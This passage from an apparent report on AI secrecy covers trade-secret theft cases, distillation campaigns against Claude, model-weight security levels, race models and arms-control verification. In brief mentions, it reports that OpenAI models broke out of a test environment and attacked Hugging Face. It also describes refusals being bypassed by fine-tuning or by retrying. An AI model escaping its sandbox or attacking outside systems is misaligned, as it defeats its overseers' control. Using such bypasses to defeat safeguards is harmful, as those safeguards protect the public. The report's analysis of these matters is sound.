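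Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so such a low range suggests that prosecutors could prove little loss. A Stocktwits headline had described Ding as sentenced in March, but the article beneath it, Suresh (2026), *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’*, said that sentencing was still pending.

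Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution to Google. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* puts it at $2,500.

The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements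 had "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

### Staff who move to a rival

Companies cannot easily stop employees from joining competitors, especially in California, where the law voids most agreements not to compete. A departing researcher may lawfully take general skills to a new job, but not confidential files or specific trade secrets. It can be hard to separate general skills from trade secrets.

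Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and founded a start-up that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo became suspicious after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's own. Waymo then found that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. A Broadcom engineer who took trade secrets before he left and consulted them at a Chinese start-up was sentenced to eight months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*).

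AI developers have begun to sue over similar claims. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI file a new version. She found that xAI had described its former employees' conduct but had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI.

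That distinction makes these suits hard to win. A company can often show from its own logs that someone copied a file before leaving. To hold the new employer responsible, it needs evidence that the employer encouraged the copying, obtained the secret, or used it, and that evidence is usually on the employer's servers.

### Hackers and suppliers

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details from employees' conversations about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from *The New York Times*. Other developers may also have chosen not to disclose breaches.

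Hackers can also attack a company's suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who used the Claude model to speed up their attacks. They broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In other intrusions, they stole keys to AI services from the victims' software vendors, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic discovered these operations because the hackers were using its model.

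The same Anthropic report describes a hacking group that it links to Russian espionage. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers.

Contractors can expose secrets without hacking. *Business Insider* reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, which prepares training data, had kept thousands of pages of client project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some pages concerned confidential work for Google, Meta and xAI. Scale AI restricted access after the journalists found the documents. A developer that guards its own network can still lose information this way, because its contractors need to know what it wants its model to learn.

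### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Intelligence services may also recruit someone who works at a technology company or is close to its executives. The evidence is usually classified, so the public rarely sees a proven case. The best-known recent example rests largely on allegations by unnamed officials.

*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, October 29, 2026) reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been a top executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Surveillance reportedly revealed that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The sources had been briefed on the surveillance and spoke anonymously because the intelligence was classified.

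Swan and colleagues could not establish what information she had passed to Beijing, when she began or whether it was valuable. When officials briefed President Trump about a year earlier, they did not believe that Jensen Huang knew she was gathering intelligence. Some senior officials have since questioned that assessment. Nvidia said customers like Megaspeed received ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets. The Chinese embassy called the American claims "groundless smears and slanders".

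Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her in November, resigned, and returned as chief executive 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board (Lau and colleagues). He told a Senate committee on December 3 that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about her, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

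The hearing also covered chip smuggling, which is separate from the theft of secrets. Huang conceded that others had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, but was investigating (Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026)). Senators were incredulous that Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed continued until early 2026, even though Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025 (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*).

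After closed sessions with Huang and the lawyer, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia probably had controls "like a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). None of this shows that Nvidia lost a trade secret, but if the officials are right, a foreign service got close to the head of the most important AI chip company, and the US government chose not to warn him.

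### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A competitor can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into its developer's systems. The competitor sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers. Distillation doesn't reveal the stronger model's weights or training methods, but it can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently.

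Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of getting around this restriction with fraudulent accounts, often through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has since made larger accusations.

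| Date of Anthropic's claim | Accused developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | See above |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
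| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

The June figures come from a letter to two senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The September figures come from WDEZ, a US radio station's site, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would probably count some exchanges twice.

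Anthropic said it had identified the February campaigns from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised requests and shared payment methods. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

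By September the methods had changed. Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own and used them for training. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The relaying also exposed the customers' secrets to Anthropic. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had asked about a person tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras. Similar traffic through DeepSeek contained working login details for a Russian government database.

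In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google said the same month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's evidence, because it is in the company's own logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips. It argues that their fast progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges alone can't prove this.

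In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though they said it might have absorbed some from web pages. It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have helped the company. They are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words used to train a base model. But one important later stage of R1's training used only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could matter at that stage.

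### Is distillation theft?

Anthropic accuses the developers of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it calls distillation itself a widely used and legitimate method. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. According to Fortune (2026), the line between the accused developers' conduct and standard industry practice is unclear.

US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which favours the Chinese developers. Anthropic also sells Claude's answers to customers, so it would struggle to claim that an ordinary answer was secret. Copyright is unlikely to help Anthropic much either, since US law requires a work to have a human author.

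But the federal trade-secret statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false identities looks like misrepresentation. The scale may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that copying so many could still be misappropriation of the database behind them.

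The trade-secret claim seems strongest when a developer tries to reconstruct the reasoning that a model doesn't normally show to users, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. Collecting ordinary answers is better described as breach of contract, and possibly fraud, than as theft. Critics point out that AI companies trained their models on other people's writing without permission. This doesn't excuse the false accounts, but it weakens the companies' moral case.

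### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights, introduced earlier, defines five levels of security by the attacker that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
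| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company at level three would keep its weights on a few controlled systems, limit who can access them and watch for unusual behaviour by staff. RAND judged that no company could reach level five at the time.

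Published judgements since then put the leading developers well below level four. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, expected the leading US company to be at level two in early 2026 and working towards level three. Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said the new measures should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically targeted the company. This would nearly meet level three on RAND's scale.

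These are forecasts and a company's own claims, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit. The Hugging Face attack is also concerning, because a human intruder might have exploited the same weaknesses that let OpenAI's models break out of their test environment, though the models were not trying to steal weights. The frameworks that SB 53 requires can't settle the question, because developers may redact security details.

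RAND's levels also cover only weights. A company could protect its weights very well and still fail to protect documents like the ones Ding copied, or conversations like the ones a hacker read at OpenAI.

### Have transparency laws leaked secrets?

None of the thefts or alleged thefts described above depended on a public-records request or a mandatory safety disclosure. This is weak evidence that such laws are a minor risk, because they have had few chances to expose anything valuable. SB 53 and AB 2013 have been in force for less than a year, and neither they nor FOIA require disclosure of much technical detail.

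A leak through a published document would also be hard to notice. A rival that learned something from the document would have broken no law and would have no reason to mention it, so there would be no strange upload to investigate and no trial. But a company that had suffered real damage would have good reason to say so, because it could use the example in court or to lobby legislators. xAI had such an opportunity in its suit over AB 2013, but the judge found its claims too general.

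Companies in other industries have had secrets disclosed by accident. In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency mistakenly released the confidential formula of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup in response to a FOIA request. In 2023, in a dispute over Microsoft's purchase of a games company, Sony gave a court documents that someone had redacted with a marker pen. Scanned copies became public, and readers could make out the budgets of some of Sony's best-known games. In both cases, the law allowed the owner to keep the information confidential.

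Records requests can also help a company that suspects theft. Before Waymo sued Uber in 2017, it asked Nevada officials for Uber's regulatory filings. The filings described a custom laser sensor that Uber had developed, and Waymo used them as evidence in the lawsuit. Uber could reasonably have complained that a competitor had used public records to learn about its technology.

Confidential disclosure creates another copy for someone to steal. In 2015 the US government's personnel office revealed that hackers had taken background records on about 21.5 million people. A short safety summary would be of little use to a thief, but the weights and source code that EU officials can now demand would be worth far more. Officials who copied them would need security at least as good as the developer's.

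### The costs of tighter security

Researchers work faster when they can read each other's code and discuss failed experiments. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had isolated some systems from the internet, added fingerprint checks, and restricted information about sensitive projects to approved staff. Those staff had to check that colleagues were also approved before discussing the work in shared offices. As in compartmented government projects, restricting information can hide problems from people who would have recognised them. It can also lead staff to repeat work a colleague has already done.

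Strict security can also make hiring harder. Researchers who want to publish may prefer a university or a more open company. Background checks slow recruitment, and some applicants will not accept monitoring of their messages and devices. Losing good people for these reasons may reduce a company's lead more than theft would have, though nobody has measured this well.

Suspicion of Chinese staff would be particularly damaging. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many have no connection with the Chinese government. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no bias in its prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful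 perception of bias. When Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

Defenders of stricter screening can point out that the Chinese government recruits people abroad and can put pressure on their relatives at home. This is a good reason to protect and advise employees who might be targets, but a poor reason to exclude them, because nationality is a weak predictor of what any one employee will do. Google could have caught Ding from his uploads to a personal account, his undisclosed second job and the use of his badge while he was abroad. The same checks would apply to every employee, and a check on downloads might also have caught Levandowski, whose case had nothing to do with China.

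## Does secrecy slow an AI race or make it more dangerous?

Secrecy probably slows an AI race a little, because rivals have to rediscover methods they can't read about or steal. Its effect on danger depends on what developers keep secret. A developer that hides a training method keeps its lead longer and can use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. If it hides its progress, rivals have to guess how far it has got, and they may cut corners to beat a competitor that is well behind them.

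### A race in which caution costs speed

An early model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up in order to finish first. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's capability has no bearing on another's.
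- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at an enmity (*e*) of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, capability matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

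Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Who takes the most risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ *en* | All teams equally |
| Only its own capability | *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | Weak teams |
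| Everyone's capability | Gap between the top two ÷ *e* | Teams that are close together |

A team that knows nothing has to weigh two effects of cutting its safety slightly. The cut makes the team more likely to win, and this benefit is larger when enmity is high and smaller when capability matters more. It also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ ÷ (*en*).

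Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety, and A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 with no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, its safety level under the formula is half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, B can see that it might win by dropping its precautions. It loses nothing by trying, because A's success would be as bad for B as a disaster. Without precautions B would score 1.2, so A has to cut its own safety to about 0.3 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

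Now suppose B's capability is only 0.4. Even with no precautions, B can't beat the 0.5 that A scores with complete safety. If A knows this, it can take every precaution. If A knows only its own capability, it still chooses a safety level of 0.75, because B might be stronger.

| What each team knows | Risk if A = 1.5, B = 1.2 | Risk if A = 1.5, B = 0.4 | Average risk over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
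| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing about rivals therefore reduces the danger when teams are far apart and raises it when they are close. In this example, the increase outweighs the reduction, so knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous on average.

The difference grows as capability becomes more important. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, two strong teams will also take large risks if their capabilities are close. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of at least 2, the average risk is 4/(3µ²) when each knows only its own capability, and (3µ − 1)/(3µ²) when each knows both. At a µ of 4, these averages are 8% and 23%.

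Lower enmity can reverse the result. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the average risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. Adding more teams usually increases the risk. In the original example, five teams that know nothing would face a 60% risk, while two would face none.

### How far can the model be trusted?

The safest condition in the model has little practical use because it requires teams not to know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers today test their models constantly, so secrecy can't keep them from learning their own capabilities. The useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capabilities and teams that also know their rivals'.

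That comparison assumes that even a tiny lead guarantees victory, that every precaution slows a team down (although some safety work also makes a product more reliable), that teams cannot make agreements, and that no government can step in. In the model, information about a rival changes how a team behaves but doesn't make it more capable, so the model applies much better to publishing test scores than to publishing methods. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which teams would need in order to agree to slow down.

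Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They describe a race between two states, and give the first state this chance of winning:

exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 0, both states are equally likely to win. A state whose *k* is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 57% of the time when *m* is 1, 82% when *m* is 5, and 95% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the original model, in which the leader always wins.

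The effect of information depends on how much luck decides the race. If cutting corners barely improves the odds of winning, two states that know they are close have little reason to do it. As *m* falls, both quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

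Their best historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident of success. The United States spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which alone would explain much of the secrecy and hurry.

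Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project at first, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information about a rival may prevent a race from starting but not be enough to stop one already under way.

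The other cases are less convincing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile gap as a race that secrecy made worse, but building too many missiles is different from skimping on the safety of a new invention. They contrast the public launch of Sputnik, which the United States answered with its own satellite within four months, with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which did not set off a race. But South Africa's neighbours were nowhere near building a bomb, so there may have been no race to avoid.

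It is unclear how decisive an AI race would be. If more computing power reliably produces a better model, a developer with more chips can be fairly sure of staying ahead, and news of a close race is dangerous. If progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, luck matters more and openness about capabilities looks safer. Developers' beliefs also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk by persuading competitors that cutting corners will help them win.

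The paper also models races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes races more dangerous in the model because each side benefits less from its own precautions. The scenario seems closer to AI development, where accidents can happen before anyone has won or released anything. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

A large lead may not reduce the risk between bitter rivals either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A competitor that is far behind and dreads losing has more reason to take risks.

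### Sharing the technology itself

These models largely leave out what happens when a developer shares its methods, which also helps its rivals catch up. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers this and distinguishes the kinds of information a developer might share.

| What the developer shares | Short-run effect | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Existing techniques spread faster and cost less | A closer race, with less room for caution |
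| Data | Others can build on it | Removes another advantage that separates competitors |
| Safety methods and known risks | Beneficial | Beneficial, if little else leaks with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Others can plan and adapt | Mixed: better oversight, but possibly a fiercer race |
| Goals, plans and governance | More trust | Generally beneficial |

Bostrom names data as one form of openness but does not assess it separately. The table's entries for data follow from his argument that if all developers had the same algorithms, most of the remaining differences between them would come from unequal access to data and computing power.

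He thinks almost any increase in openness would help in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. His long-run worry is about the last stage of a race to build AI more capable than humans. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to build and test its controls. With a year's lead, it can wait. If several competitors have the same code, at least one of them may go ahead without the controls. A close race also makes it harder to use a safety method that slows the AI down or limits what it can do.

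This is a strong argument against publishing the most advanced methods, but it assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. A company could instead spend the extra time on new products. Secrecy also makes a small group more likely to control the benefits of advanced AI, which openness would spread more widely. Bostrom answers that a world with many independent developers might be less able to coordinate against shared dangers. He also doubts that rival AIs would keep each other in check, particularly if they all used the same published design and had the same flaw.

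The best safety argument for openness is that it lets outside researchers study AI systems. Bostrom points out that developers find out quickly if their AI doesn't work, but can deceive themselves for much longer about whether it is safe. Outsiders might correct that bias, and may care more about safety than about improving the product. However, the access they need to study a system can also help them copy it.

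A developer could publish early and become secretive later, because a method published many years before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway. OpenAI has roughly followed this path. But a developer that can become secretive at any time has not really promised to share the benefits. Bostrom thinks a credible promise to share them would reduce the pressure to race, because competitors would expect to gain even if they lost.

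### Inspections that reveal too much

Competitors could also agree to limit dangerous development and let each other verify compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom reach such agreements about weapons. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side attack. For example, if deterring cheating requires at least a 70% chance of detection, but inspections that give more than a 50% chance would expose too many military secrets, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

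In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible without this conflict between transparency and security, however tempting cheating might be. The two sides could increase inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and both would avoid the cost of an arms race.

Iraq's dispute with the United States after 1991 shows how serious the problem can be. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected him from assassination, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had no banned weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections hadn't threatened Hussein's security, Iraq would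 have accepted them in full and both sides could have avoided the war.

An AI agreement would run into similar difficulties. Inspectors checking whether a country was training a forbidden model might need to look inside a data centre that also held valuable weights and algorithmic secrets. They could learn those secrets, or notice weaknesses that hackers could use later. A country might therefore refuse inspections even if it was complying, and its rival might assume it was cheating.

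*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds that arms control agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widespread in the economy. Almost no agreements emerged in that category, which included drones and cyber weapons. AI seems to belong there too. The same chips can train a military model or run a customer service chatbot, and one data centre may do both.

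Several things can ease the trade-off:

- A country may be able to check without anyone's cooperation. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could easily see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Large data centres are visible from above, so a limit on their total capacity would be easier to check than a limit on what people do inside them.
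- The site may hold few other secrets. A data centre that does nothing except train one declared model would be safer to inspect than one that also serves the military.
- Inspectors may be able to use a narrow test. In the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Belfield describes a comparable idea for AI, which Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.
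- A third party may do the checking and report only whether each side has complied. Both sides have to trust it to be competent, impartial and discreet.

Shavit's chip test would protect secrets well, but a busy chip might be serving ordinary customers, so the auditor would have to compare the results with the owner's records and perhaps inspect some computations more closely.

Politics as well as technology affects whether rivals reach an agreement. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

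A leader can also offer knowledge in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Secrecy is useful here because the leader would have nothing to offer if it had already published everything.

### Profits, newcomers and repeated work

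Companies keep methods secret mainly to earn money from them. If rivals could copy every discovery immediately, a developer would have less reason to fund expensive research. Economists have long recognised that some protection from copying may raise prices now but lead to more inventions later.

Developers can still profit from ideas they publish, though. Bostrom notes that rivals need time to copy even a published method, so its inventor still gets a head start. The inventor may also own something the idea makes more valuable. For example, a company with huge data centres could profit from a published training method that let it use its chips more efficiently. Publishing also attracts researchers who want to build a reputation.

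The effect of openness on the pace of research depends partly on whether a company chooses it or a law requires it. A company that chooses to publish will probably speed up the field, since its rivals can still profit from their own secrets. A law that made every company publish might also reduce investment across the field, and Bostrom could not say whether this would outweigh the gains from sharing.

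Secrecy is mostly a disadvantage for newcomers. Suppose a competitive model depends on ten methods. If the leaders publish nine, a small team has a chance of succeeding with one good idea, but if they publish none, it has to discover all ten. Bostrom argues that closed development therefore strongly favours large groups, whose chance of winning grows faster than their size. Openness would help small companies less today if they can't afford the chips to use what they learn. Secret rules can add to the disadvantage, a complaint smaller developers have made about the US review framework.

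Secrecy also makes companies repeat each other's failures. If five developers each spend $20 million finding out that a method doesn't work, the field has spent $80 million more than it needed to. They may repeat dangerous mistakes too, since a company that keeps an accident secret gives others no chance to fix the same weakness.

Rivals often catch up despite secrecy. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that detailed information about a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. Release dates suggest that AI developers don't stay ahead for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its methods secret. That December, Google announced a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests, and Anthropic did the same the following March. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to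 reason at length before answering, and hid its full reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek published a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming.

These dates can't show how much the secrecy delayed anyone. Rivals may have made the same discoveries independently, started their own projects earlier, or used distillation, and the companies chose which test results to advertise. But if secrecy preserves a lead for only a few months, the leader has little time for caution. Bostrom's hypothetical six-month pause would have lasted longer than OpenAI's entire lead over DeepSeek.

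Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change employers. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper eventually left Google, and several founded AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Even people who take no trade secrets know from experience which approaches tend to fail.

### Which information is worth sharing?

Developers should share most of what they learn about safety. Sharing makes precautions cheaper and better, so developers are less tempted to give them up, whoever is ahead. News of an accident can also keep others from repeating it. The main exception is a safety method that also makes models more capable, as training on human preferences did when it helped make chatbots commercially successful. Flaws also need to stay secret until someone fixes them.

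The arguments also favour openness about goals, plans and who makes decisions inside a company. Enmity increases the danger in both race models, and competitors have less reason to fear losing to a developer that has made believable commitments about what it will do if it wins. General promises won't help much, because competitors can't check them.

The case for publishing capabilities is more mixed. Anyone can test a released model, so the important secret is usually how good the unreleased ones are. Publishing this could calm a rival that has overestimated the leader, or alarm one that learns it is only slightly behind. A developer can't predict which will happen, because it doesn't know its rivals' secrets either. Developers also have a commercial reason to announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so voluntary disclosure may make a race look closer and faster than it is.

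The safety arguments favour keeping the newest and most powerful training methods secret, although secrecy hinders newcomers and academics. These arguments weaken as a method ages and rivals discover it independently. A developer that cites safety to justify keeping such a method secret should be able to say what precautions it is taking with the time it gains.

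## Does releasing model weights help or harm safety?

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it, repair it and use it to defend their own systems. It also lets criminals use it, and the developer can't stop them or take the model back. For language models with modest abilities, the harm has probably been small. The dispute is now about models that can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Whether releasing those models helps or harms safety depends largely on whether defenders can fix the weaknesses the models exploit before attackers get the same tools.

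### What changes when anyone can download the weights

A request to a closed model goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it, record it, ban the customer or switch the model off. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer sends the developer nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers and hosting sites can stop further downloads, but people keep the copies they have and can pass them on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were circulating publicly within weeks.

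Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers got past refusals without fine-tuning. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers simply tried again a few times until it complied.

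Honest users benefit from the same freedom. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can look inside the model, fix a fault or improve its performance in a neglected language. The largest open models still need expensive servers, but models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best AI systems within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

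### The case for release

Some safety research requires model weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. Hossain and colleagues also needed weights to try to remove the safeguards from 21 models. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments, and that built-in safety measures can block studies of harmful behaviour.

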